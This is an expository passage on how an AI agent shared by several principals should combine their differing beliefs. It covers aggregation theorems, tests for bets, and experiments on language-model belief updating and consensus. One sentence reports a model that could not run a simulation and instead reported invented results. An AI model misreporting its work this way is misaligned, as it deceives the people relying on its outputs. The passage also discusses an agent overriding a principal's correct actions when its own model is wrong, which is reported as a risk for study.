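Bob ends up with $19.25 whatever he chooses, so if Alice lowers the price of the bet slightly, he will pick it. The bet also has the largest combined value. Alice gains much more than Bob because she posts the prices, so Ogaku adds an auction for the right to go first. The auction divides the gains equally, which here gives each of them $27. But Alice can set these prices only if she knows how Bob values each policy, and therefore what he believes. The procedure also requires money payments and a commitment to honor the result.

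### Keeping the loser in the deal

Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob knows he will get nothing. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their theorem helps only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. This condition is hardest to meet in the case that worries Critch most, where two states share a powerful AI system to avoid a race to build separate ones. A state that saw its weight falling towards zero could go back to building its own system.

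Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, had already dropped this condition in a model of people who share the risks to their incomes. They wanted to explain patterns in stock market returns, but their result applies closely to a shared agent. Anyone in the model can leave the arrangement at any time and live on their own income from then on. With two people, in the best arrangement that neither will ever want to leave, the weights move with the likelihood ratio, as in Critch and Russell's theorem, unless one person's weight would fall so low that they would leave. In that case, their weight stops at the lowest level that keeps them in.

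A person who is permanently wrong therefore keeps some share forever, whereas in Blume and Easley's model that person's share shrinks to almost nothing. This protection also makes the bet smaller. Suppose the robot can cut the cake into quarters, where one quarter is worth 10 and three quarters are worth 25. Either principal could leave after seeing the cake and get something worth 10, so the robot can give the winner at most three quarters. Each principal expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than the 27 from a binding bet but more than the 20 from an even split. If leaving were worth 20, the robot could only split the cake evenly.

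To apply this rule, the agent must know what each principal would get by leaving. In Beker and Espino's model, everyone's income is known, so nobody can misstate it. Principals who share a machine may be able to misstate how well they could do alone, and Critch notes that a principal has a reason to exaggerate this, because doing so may give her a higher weight.

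## Whether consent that rests on opposite beliefs should count

Before anyone sees the cake, Alice and Bob both want the robot to bet it on the colour, because each thinks the other is wrong. Under Critch and Russell's rule, the robot carries out the bet because both want it. Several economists and philosophers deny that this kind of agreement justifies anything. Their argument grew out of proofs that a group can't follow every preference its members share and also reason like one person with one set of beliefs.

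### One belief for a whole group

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked how a group could form its own beliefs and utilities and then maximise expected utility. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. The group also had to adopt any belief that all its members shared, and its choices had to be Pareto-optimal. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, under which the group always copies the beliefs of one particular member, meets these conditions.

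In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reached a similar result for Savage's theory of choice. He required only that the group obey the same axioms as its members and follow any preference they all share. If the members' beliefs or tastes are diverse enough, some member must then dictate the group's beliefs, its utilities or both.

The cake shows why. To follow every shared preference, the group must value a policy at a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each based on that person's own beliefs. Let Alice's weight be a and Bob's be b, and count throwing the cake away as zero. Each colour then adds the following to the group's value for a policy:

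| Policy | From the chance of red | From the chance of green |
|---|---|---|
| Give the cake to Alice | 0.9 × 30a = 27a | 0.1 × 30a = 3a |
| Give the cake to Bob | 0.1 × 30b = 3b | 0.9 × 30b = 27b |

If a group has one belief and one utility function, each of these numbers is the utility of an outcome multiplied by the probability of the colour. The ratio between the two columns must therefore equal the group's odds on red in both rows. But the ratio is 9 to 1 in the first row and 1 to 9 in the second, so the numbers can fit one belief and one utility function only if a or b is zero, which makes every number in one row zero.

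If b is zero, the group has Alice's beliefs and utilities, and its robot gives her the cake whatever the colour. If the group must also favour options that help Bob and make no difference to Alice, this solution fails too, because a group that ignores Bob has no reason to prefer them, and none remains. Mongin proved both results in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* for any two people whose beliefs differ and whose tastes are neither the same nor exactly opposed.

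### How shifting the weights avoids the dictator

The theorems assume that the group values an outcome equally whatever the state of the world. Mongin showed that the paradox disappears without this assumption. For example, the robot could think red and green equally likely, but value giving Alice the cake at 27 if it is red and 3 if it is green, and giving Bob the cake at 3 if it is red and 27 if it is green. If it values a split at 20, it will carry out the bet, which it values at 27. Critch and Russell's hidden coin also makes the robot's values depend on the state of the world, since the robot uses Alice's utilities if her model is true and Bob's if his is.

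This escape gives the robot values that match nobody's, since neither Alice nor Bob enjoys cake more when it is one colour. We also can't tell from the robot's choices what it believes. A robot that gave red a 75% chance, but valued Alice's having the cake at 18 if it is red and 6 if it is green, would behave in exactly the same way if it adjusted its other values to match. Mongin concluded that a theory that leaves probabilities this open loses its Bayesian part along with the paradox. When he used a stricter theory that fixes the probabilities, he found dictators again, though sometimes only for some of the possible states.

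### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Most writers on these theorems would keep the single belief and drop the requirement to follow every shared preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, explain why with the example of a duel. Two gentlemen can fight or back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five sixths. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer the duel. If they had the same beliefs, at most one of them could prefer it.

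Unanimity is spurious when people agree only because their differences in belief and their differences in taste cancel out. The term comes from Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. In his example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing else.

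Mongin argues that whoever decides for a group needs reasons, and should take them from the group's members. The members' reasons for the bridge contradict each other, so their agreement doesn't oblige the organisation either to build it or to refuse. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues say that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't say that society should stop it.

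The same problem could affect language models that developers train on people's choices between two answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this training usually reduces conflicting judgements to a single score. Developers can't tell from that score whether people who preferred the same answer did so for opposite reasons.

### Following agreement only where beliefs agree

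Gilboa and colleagues propose that society should follow its members' shared preference between options only when they all agree on the probability of every outcome involved. Formally, if all the members are indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They proved that society meets this condition exactly when its beliefs and its utilities are each a weighted combination of its members'. For example, if everyone gives an event a 50% chance, everyone is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. Society must then be indifferent as well, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. Further conditions ensure that all the weights are positive.

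A robot that gives Alice and Bob equal weight under this rule starts by assigning red a 50% chance. The bet always gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, for an average of 15, while splitting gives an average of 20. So the robot splits the cake, and it would do so whatever chance it assigned to red.

This robot also treats a principal with a poor model more gently. Suppose Ada's model of the lamp predicts better than Ben's. Bayes' rule moves the robot's beliefs towards hers, as it does under Critch and Russell's theorem, but the weights on their utilities stay fixed, so Ben keeps his influence over the robot's goals. If Ada and Ben want the same thing, the two rules produce identical behaviour.

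Even agreement about probabilities can mislead, as Mongin shows with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white, and two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and report the chance that their balls match in colour. Both happen to draw white, so both say 10%, and the average of their beliefs is also 10%. But anyone who knows the set-up and hears both reports can work out that both balls are white, so the chance of a match is 100%.

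Later writers call this complementary ignorance. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that a geometric average, which multiplies people's probabilities together, avoids it. In the urn example, the first person rules out every pair of balls in which hers is black, and the second does the same for his, so the only pair left is two white balls. The two could also tell each other their probabilities and revise them, as in Aumann's theorem. The ordinary average is therefore safest when the principals still disagree after sharing what they know.

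### A test for bets

The averaging rule ranks every option. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a more cautious test that only checks whether a particular change is an improvement. One option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if

- everyone whom the change affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and
- there is at least one belief such that, if they all held it, they would all still prefer the change.

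Alice prefers the bet to a split only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third. No single belief satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the test, although both principals want it.

People can pass the test while disagreeing widely. In another of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but can't face the risk of paying for it herself. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, thinks the chance is 30%. He puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain $800,000. Both would still want this deal if they shared Agnes's belief, because its appeal comes from moving the risk to someone who can bear it, not from their disagreement.

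A bookmaker can exploit people who agree to a deal that fails the test. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to a split, which shows that Alice gives red more than a two-thirds chance and Bob gives green more than a two-thirds chance. If both value small sums of money in proportion to their size, a bookmaker can sell Alice a ticket that pays $1 if the cake is red, and sell Bob one that pays $1 if it is green, for 60 cents each. He collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever color the cake is. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a bookmaker can exploit people in a similar way whenever they agree to a deal that fails the test, and that he can design the bet without knowing their exact beliefs.

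The second condition depends only on the principals' utilities, so they can't evade it by misreporting their beliefs, as Alice could under the weight-shifting rule. Gilboa and colleagues imagine an auditor who asks the parties to a financial deal for a single belief under which none of them loses. A shared robot could ask its principals for such a belief before accepting an instruction.

Principals could still cheat by adding a possibility that nobody takes seriously. Suppose Alice and Bob add to their bet that if the cake is blue, the robot will buy each of them a whole one. Both are certain that it won't be blue. But if they were certain that it would be, both would prefer the new policy to a split, so the policy passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say whoever applies the test must choose the list of possible states with care. They let the test use beliefs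 that nobody holds because, if one party must be wrong, both may be wrong.

The test also leaves many choices unsettled. Under it, the bet does not count as an improvement on a split, but the split does not rank above the bet either. The robot may do either, so the principals need some other way to choose.

### Losses whoever is right

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and condemn some bets outright. They describe a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure it was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure it was artificial. They bet $100, but could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and shared the $50 cost of a new one. Each expected to win $80 on average and pay $25 for the pillow, a gain of $55, even though together they were certain to lose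 $50.

An outsider can see the waste without knowing anything about pillows. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore test an outcome against every belief that is a weighted average of the parties' own. The outcome is belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under all of these beliefs, and belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under all of them. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. The blue cake makes no difference to this test, because any average of two beliefs that rule out blue also rules it out.

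The cake bet is inefficient by this standard. If red really has a 90% chance, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 80% and split it otherwise, which is worth 28 to her and 4 to him. A similar improvement exists for every chance of red between 10% and 90%. Always splitting the cake, by contrast, is efficient under all these beliefs.

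This verdict depends on the principals' dislike of risk, because each of them values half a cake at 20, which is more than half the 30 they assign to a whole one. If they valued half a cake at only 15, the bet would move cake from one to the other without reducing the total value. The table shows what the robot would do under each rule in both cases, with equal weights where the rule needs them.

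| Rule | Half a cake is worth 20 | Half a cake is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the weights towards the better predictor | Carry out the bet | Carry out the bet |
| Hold one belief and follow every shared preference | Give everything to one principal | Give everything to one principal |
| Average the beliefs and the utilities | Split the cake | Either |
| No-betting test | Either, but the agreement to bet is no reason to bet | Either, but the agreement to bet is no reason to bet |
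| Belief-neutral test | Reject the bet | Either |

### The case for honouring the bet

A robot that refuses the bet overrules the only two people it serves. Each thinks the refusal leaves them 7 worse off, and the designer who built in the refusal seems to have put her own beliefs above theirs. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that a planner shouldn't freely overturn the beliefs people reveal, and it is unclear whose beliefs a planner should use instead.

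But the designer needs no opinion about the cake, because she relies only on the claim that Alice and Bob can't both be right to be so confident, which they both accept. The no-betting test is also less intrusive than it sounds, because it applies outside beliefs only to changes that everyone already wants. The belief-neutral test is easier to call intrusive, since it can condemn an outcome even when there is no single alternative that both parties would prefer, given their own beliefs.

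A deeper objection is that beliefs deserve as much respect as tastes. On one reading of Savage, probabilities and utilities are just parts of a formula describing what a person would choose. Alice's preference for the bet is then as much her own as a preference for apples over bananas, and nobody should ask whether it rests on a mistake. Gilboa and colleagues call this view coherent but reply, as Aumann did, that tastes are personal in a way that probabilities are not. They add that economists expect news to change people's probabilities but not their tastes. Once the robot has cut the cake, the outcome will have gone against one principal's confident forecast, something that cannot happen to a taste for apples.

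Principals also have a right to decide, which doesn't depend on whether their decision is good for them. Mongin points out that people may all vote tactically for the same candidate, even if some of them like that candidate least. The vote makes the winner legitimate even though the voters don't share a preference. In the same way, Alice and Bob's signed instruction can give the robot authority to carry out the bet, even if their agreement isn't evidence that the bet is good for them.

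This seems the best argument for honouring the bet. It is strongest when the principals have shared their information, understand that they disagree, and bet only what belongs to them. It is much weaker when two governments instruct a shared system and their citizens will bear the loss. Refusing such bets also creates a practical problem, because principals who each expect 27 from a robot that allows the bet may not want one that always splits.

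### Principals who are unsure

Few people could say whether they are 90% or 80% sure of a cake's colour. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person has a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single one. She ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in her range. Otherwise she may reserve judgement.

Suppose Alice's range for red is 40–90% and Bob's is 10–60%. The bet is then worth anything from 12 to 27 to each of them, so neither can say whether it beats a split, and they no longer agree to bet. In 2016 Danan and colleagues proved that a group can follow every ranking its members share, and still give everyone some weight, if their ranges overlap. Otherwise it has to ignore somebody. The group's own range must lie inside the overlap, which here is 40–60%. With equal weights, the robot splits the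 cake.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap isn't enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In this model, each person gives every probability p a number c(p), which is zero for the most plausible ones and larger for less plausible ones. She ranks an option at least as high as another if, for every p,

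expected gain from switching to it + c(p) ≥ 0

The group can then give everyone some weight only if at least one probability is most plausible to all of them. If Alice's single most plausible chance of red is 51% and Bob's is 50%, the group must give one of them no weight, even if both are very unsure.

The proof relies on finding a probability that the group takes more seriously than Alice does, after allowing for her weight. One can then design a gamble that affects only Alice and does badly only if that probability is right. Alice accepts the gamble and Bob is indifferent, so the group should accept it too, but given its own beliefs, the group should refuse.

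Kurata and Nakamura (2025) asked in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* whether a group should also respect its members' doubts. They considered the principle that if no member ranks X at least as high as Y, the group shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians both put the chance of an event between 20% and 80%. A reform would give the first politician 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and would give the second the reverse. The status quo gives both 0.

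At a probability of 80%, the first politician expects to gain 10 from the reform, so she can't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. The second can't either, because of the 20% probability. Under the principle, neither can the group, although the two are certain to lose a total of 40 from the reform. This is spurious unanimity again, even though both have exactly the same range of beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura proved that, if tastes are diverse enough, a group can follow the principle only by taking its tastes from one member, or from members who all hold the same precise probability.

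They therefore limit the principle to cases where the members' tastes agree. Suppose Ada and Ben are considering new rollers for the press. Both value the repair at 30 if the rollers are the problem and −70 if they aren't, so it is worth doing if the chance that the rollers are to blame is at least 70%. Ada puts that chance at 60–80% and Ben at 20–30%, so neither can say that the repair is at least as good as leaving the press alone.

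Danan and colleagues' rule for cases of shared taste would let the mechanic settle on any belief between 20% and 80%. He could choose 80% and fit the rollers, although neither owner was convinced. Kurata and Nakamura's rule prevents this. For every pair of probabilities, one from Ada's range and one from Ben's, the mechanic's range must include a weighted average of the two. For the pair 60% and 30%, he must keep some probability between them, and the repair looks like a mistake at any such probability, so he can't conclude that it is worth doing. The theorem doesn't settle what he should do while he is in doubt. He could leave the press alone or ask the owners.

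## Experiments with machines that exchange beliefs or infer them

An agent that follows any of these rules must update its own beliefs correctly and know what its principals believe. For two machines that talk to each other, the agreement theorems similarly require a common prior, correct updating, and announcements that each can rely on. In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models did well when they could work through a fully specified problem in writing, but much worse when they had to answer immediately or rely on each other's stated probabilities.

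### Sending choices or probabilities

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, asked what two machines should tell each other when each has part of the evidence and can send only short messages. They start with an example that uses three bits, retold here with fair coins. Alice sees the first and third coins, Bob sees the second, and they must choose left or right. The chance that right is correct starts at 50% and changes in three steps:

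- It rises 20 points if the first coin is heads and falls 20 if it is tails.
- It moves 15 points in the same direction as the first step if the second coin is heads, and in the opposite direction if it is tails.
- It moves 10 points in the same direction as the second step if the third coin is heads, and in the opposite direction if it is tails.

If the coins land heads, tails, heads, the chance that right is correct is 50 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 45%, so left is slightly better.

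| Speaker | Message if they exchange probabilities of right | Message if they exchange choices |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | Right |
| Bob | 55% | Right |
| Alice | 45% | Right |

When Alice says 70%, Bob can tell that the first coin was heads. From his reply of 55%, she can tell that the second was tails and work out the exact answer. If they exchange only choices, Bob says "right" whichever way his coin fell, because the 15 points from his coin can't outweigh the 20 from the first. Alice learns nothing from him and sticks with "right". They make the wrong choice whenever the second coin is tails and the third is heads, which is a quarter of the time. These mistakes lower their accuracy only slightly, because the two options are then almost equally good. Exchanging probabilities leads to the correct action 72.5% of the time, and exchanging choices 70%.

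Shi and colleagues then used a maze task that Davidson and colleagues designed in 2025. Each maze is a six-by-six grid with one route to the goal. Each machine receives a random half of the squares, and together they have the whole maze. They exchange four messages before each move, and they fail the maze if they make a single wrong move.

The first players were small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, trained from scratch on this task. Networks that sent probabilities solved more mazes with each round of messages, while those that sent only moves did not improve. The sender in each round was a newly trained network, so the improvement could come only from the messages.

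### Why stated probabilities needed correcting

Alice could decode Bob's 55% because it was exactly what he should have believed. Shi and colleagues also considered a speaker who misjudges his confidence and drifts towards the previous speaker's number:

report = 50% + c × (correct probability − 50%) + λ × (previous report − 50%)

An accurate speaker has c = 1 and λ = 0. Suppose Bob has c = 1/2 and λ = 1. With the same coins, he reports 50 + 2.5 + 20 = 72.5%. Alice expects to hear either 55% or 85%. She interprets 72.5% as 85%, the closer of the two, and concludes that his coin was heads. She ends up at 95% when the correct answer is 45%.

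A small program can correct this by learning from past cases. When Alice said 70% and Bob said 72.5%, "right" was the correct answer 55% of the time, so the program can learn to replace Bob's number with 55%. The corrected messages then satisfy conversation calibration, the condition that the doctor and the diagnostic program needed. When the researchers distorted the trained networks' messages in both ways, performance collapsed. A correction based on both the current and the previous message restored nearly all of it.

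They then tested four of OpenAI's pretrained language models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-4.1-mini) on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. Stating probabilities worked slightly better than naming a move for GPT-4.1-mini and no better for the other three. The stated probabilities didn't match how often the moves were correct, so the next speaker couldn't rely on them to update its own beliefs. After Shi and colleagues corrected the probabilities with programs trained on 100 other mazes, every model's average success rate at least doubled, but all four still did far worse than the specially trained networks.

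The direction of the route explains part of this gain. The route runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right helped GPT-5.4-nano about as much as the trained correction did. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the crude rule after several rounds, which is modest evidence that the model used the finer detail in the probabilities.

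Longer messages did not help either. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes even when they could read their partner's full response. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole maze itself, so it could find a route but couldn't combine its half of the map with what its partner wrote.

### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

The maze study measured how well machines work together, which depends on much more than how they update their beliefs. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updating alone. For example, they measured the probabilities a model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the end of a sentence about the speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker mentioned liking social observers. Under Bayes' theorem, the probabilities the model assigns to that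 remark given each author determine how far its odds between the two should move.

The correlation between the actual and the required changes rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But every model's changes were too small. The Qwen model's were about 48% of the correct size on a logarithmic scale. If Ada updated like this, seeing the amber lamp light up three times would take her from 20% to 65% instead of 94%. The study tested only models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, and none larger than the Qwen model.

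Larger models also have this problem when they must answer immediately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented worlds with eight classes of protein. The instructions stated the prior, how each experiment worked, and the results so far, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior. They tested Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B. Without a reasoning mode, which lets a model write out its working before it answers, all five made large errors after a few experiments. When the models also chose the experiments, their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian's.

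The three newer models came close to the exact answer when they used reasoning, and Gemma-4-31B matched the exact Bayesian throughout. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified what it needed to do but could not run a simulation, and it reported invented results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again came close to the correct posterior.

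*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), found that language models get worse at updating their beliefs over long interactions. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games, a form of poker and a hidden-identity game. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and used simple statistical tools to read beliefs from the networks' internal activity. The internal beliefs were usually more accurate than the stated ones. At first the internal beliefs changed by about the right amount, but the correlation between these changes and correct updates fell below half its initial value by the tenth round of the repeated games and by the third turn of the other two games.

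This seems to conflict with the finding by Filbry and colleagues that a reasoning model stayed mostly consistent over ten answers in a guessing game. The most likely explanation is that Sobotka and colleagues read the internal beliefs before the model had written anything, so it could not yet go back over the evidence step by step.

Another apparent conflict depends on what the researchers measured. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They concluded that large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, approximate Bayesian updating well by default, while smaller models are noisier. They based this on a moderate correlation with estimated posteriors, but a correlation can be high even if every update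 is half the correct size.

Large models could also follow instructions to update in other ways, such as

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1, and a β below 1 produces the sluggish updating that Imran and colleagues found. So a designer can make one copy of a model update less than another. The two copies could then disagree even with the same prior and evidence, and Aumann's theorem would not apply to them.

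The theorem also assumes that each party has one probability for each event. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related future events in separate chats, and for most sets of questions the answers broke the laws of probability. For instance, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes might add up to more than 100%, so a bookmaker could make a certain profit from the model. When they asked the same questions within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro made such errors in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. If a model's probability for an event varies between chats, there is no single number for another party to learn.

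A model's stated belief may also be a poor predictor of what it will do. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of the repeated games if they had acted on their internal beliefs.

Reasoning fixes the arithmetic, but the main obstacle for Ada and Ben was that they disagreed about what the lamp meant. In the protein test, by contrast, each model received the exact meaning of every result.

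### Failing to settle on a number

Machines can also fail to agree when they have no reason to prefer one outcome over another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave 4, 8 or 16 copies of a model a random number each, between 0 and 50. The copies could see each other's proposals and had 50 rounds to settle on any one of the starting numbers. A simple rule, such as "everyone adopts the highest starting number", would solve this at once.

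In 600 runs without saboteurs, the copies succeeded 41.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups succeeded less often, and most failed runs ran out of time. Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that saboteurs might be present.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, added real saboteurs to 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B. By a classical theorem, some algorithm can produce agreement if fewer than a third of the whole group are saboteurs, which here allows up to seven. With only two, the honest copies agreed in zero to eight of ten runs, depending on the settings.

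The researchers then added a standard filter, which removes the B highest and B lowest proposals before each honest copy sees the list. With two saboteurs, the honest copies now agreed in all ten runs at every setting tested. The filter was well suited to these saboteurs, which pushed towards the extremes, but a subtler one could get past it.

These models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. But the results suggest a practical remedy, which is to have an ordinary program run the agreement procedure instead of relying on the models to invent one.

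### Different information, seldom different priors

Most of these experiments gave the machines different information, and none had two machines with deliberately different priors try to reach agreement.

| Experiment | What differed between the parties |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, mazes | Information: each saw half of the maze |
| Sobotka and colleagues, games | Information: private cards, hidden roles or an opponent's hidden strategy |
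| Cheng and colleagues, trials | Information and aims: the prosecution revealed evidence to the court, and both had the same prior |
| Filbry and colleagues, proteins | Nothing: the model and the exact Bayesian had the same prior and evidence |
| Berdoz and colleagues; Anand and Pappas | Starting numbers, which were not beliefs about anything |

Imran and colleagues tested each model alone. The FrozenLake test did use principals with different models of the dynamics, but they never exchanged beliefs.

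It might seem that copies of one model at least have a common prior. According to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making AI decisions auditable, they only approximate one, and their errors are strongly correlated. It gives a formula for how many independent judges n such copies are worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent judges, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Developers can instruct copies to play different roles, but *TRACE* leaves open when these simulated differences in priors bring the benefits of real ones.

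### Mistaking a false belief for a preference

An agent and its principal often have different models of the dynamics. Ada thinks that restarting a jammed press clears the jam, but her agent knows that doing so burns out the motor. If the agent has to learn what she wants by watching her, it may use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Standard versions assume that, apart from random slips, people choose the best actions given how the world really works.

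Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that Ada wants the press to last. It thinks that an owner who wants this would restart a jammed press by mistake 10% of the time, and that an owner who wants to wreck the press would restart it 90% of the time. Each restart makes the odds that Ada wants to wreck the press nine times higher. After three restarts, the agent is 88% sure that she does. The agent has calculated correctly, but it never considered that she might be wrong about what restarting does to the press.

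The standard assumption does less harm when people know what their actions do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning to learn route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. They also stress that many sets of goals can explain the same behaviour. Allowing for false beliefs adds more explanations, since Ada may want a working press but misunderstand how it works, or she may understand it and want it broken.

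Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, got round this by first watching people do tasks whose goals were already known. If everyone knows that Ada wants a test page and she restarts the press at every jam, she probably thinks that restarting works. The method assumes that

probability of an action = exp(Q of that action) / sum of exp(Q) over all actions

Here Q is the total reward that the person expects from an action according to their own model of the dynamics. The program searches for the model that makes the observed actions most probable, then uses it to infer what the person wants in new tasks. It needs several known tasks, because with only one, any action could be explained by a model in which the person expects that action to lead straight to the goal.

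In a simulated grid world, this method accurately recovered the goals of users with false beliefs, while the standard method failed to learn them. A third method, designed to learn goals and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the first.

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing site. They played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant worked out from each command where the player expected the craft to go, and fired whichever engine would take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out the actions they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

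The better landings show that the inferred model was useful, but not that players believed it. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs but can't react in time would play much like someone who believed the inferred model. The method described a player's beliefs with at most seven numbers in tasks like this, and assumed that those beliefs stay fixed.

Later work has kept some of these ideas and narrowed others. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, but assumes the person acting knows the true state of the environment, which rules out false beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) again uses tasks with known goals, but trains a program to go directly from behaviour to goals without separately modelling how people choose. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025)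 explains mistakes by cognitive biases, including limits on what people pay attention to. These approaches could lead to different explanations of the same mistake, and an agent would need to know which explanation was right before trying to help. For example, telling Ada how the press works helps if she has a false belief about it, but not if she didn't notice the jam.

### Acting on the agent's model

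Under Critch and Russell's rule, the agent would follow Ada's mistaken model and restart the press. An assistant like the one in Lunar Lander would instead infer that she wants the jam cleared and do whatever would clear it according to its own model. This is better for her if the agent's model is right. If it is wrong, the agent will treat her correct actions as mistakes and override them. Reddy and colleagues avoided this risk by assuming that the assistant already had a correct model of the game's dynamics.

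*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs rather than experiments to study when a principal should accept such help. If she and the agent want the same thing, she should let it make every possible decision for her only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t. Suppose Ada puts the chance of a fault at 20%, then learns that her agent puts it at 80% only because it started from a different prior. Her estimate stays at 20%, so she does not totally trust the agent.

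A principal may still gain by letting her agent make a narrower set of decisions. In one of their examples, the principal gives rain a 50% chance. Her agent says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't, and she knows this. When she hears 60%, she becomes certain of rain, so she disagrees with the agent about the probability. Yet she should let it decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, whatever the ticket costs. If the price is between 40 and 60 cents, the agent buys only when it will rain. At any other price, it makes the choice she would have made at 50%.
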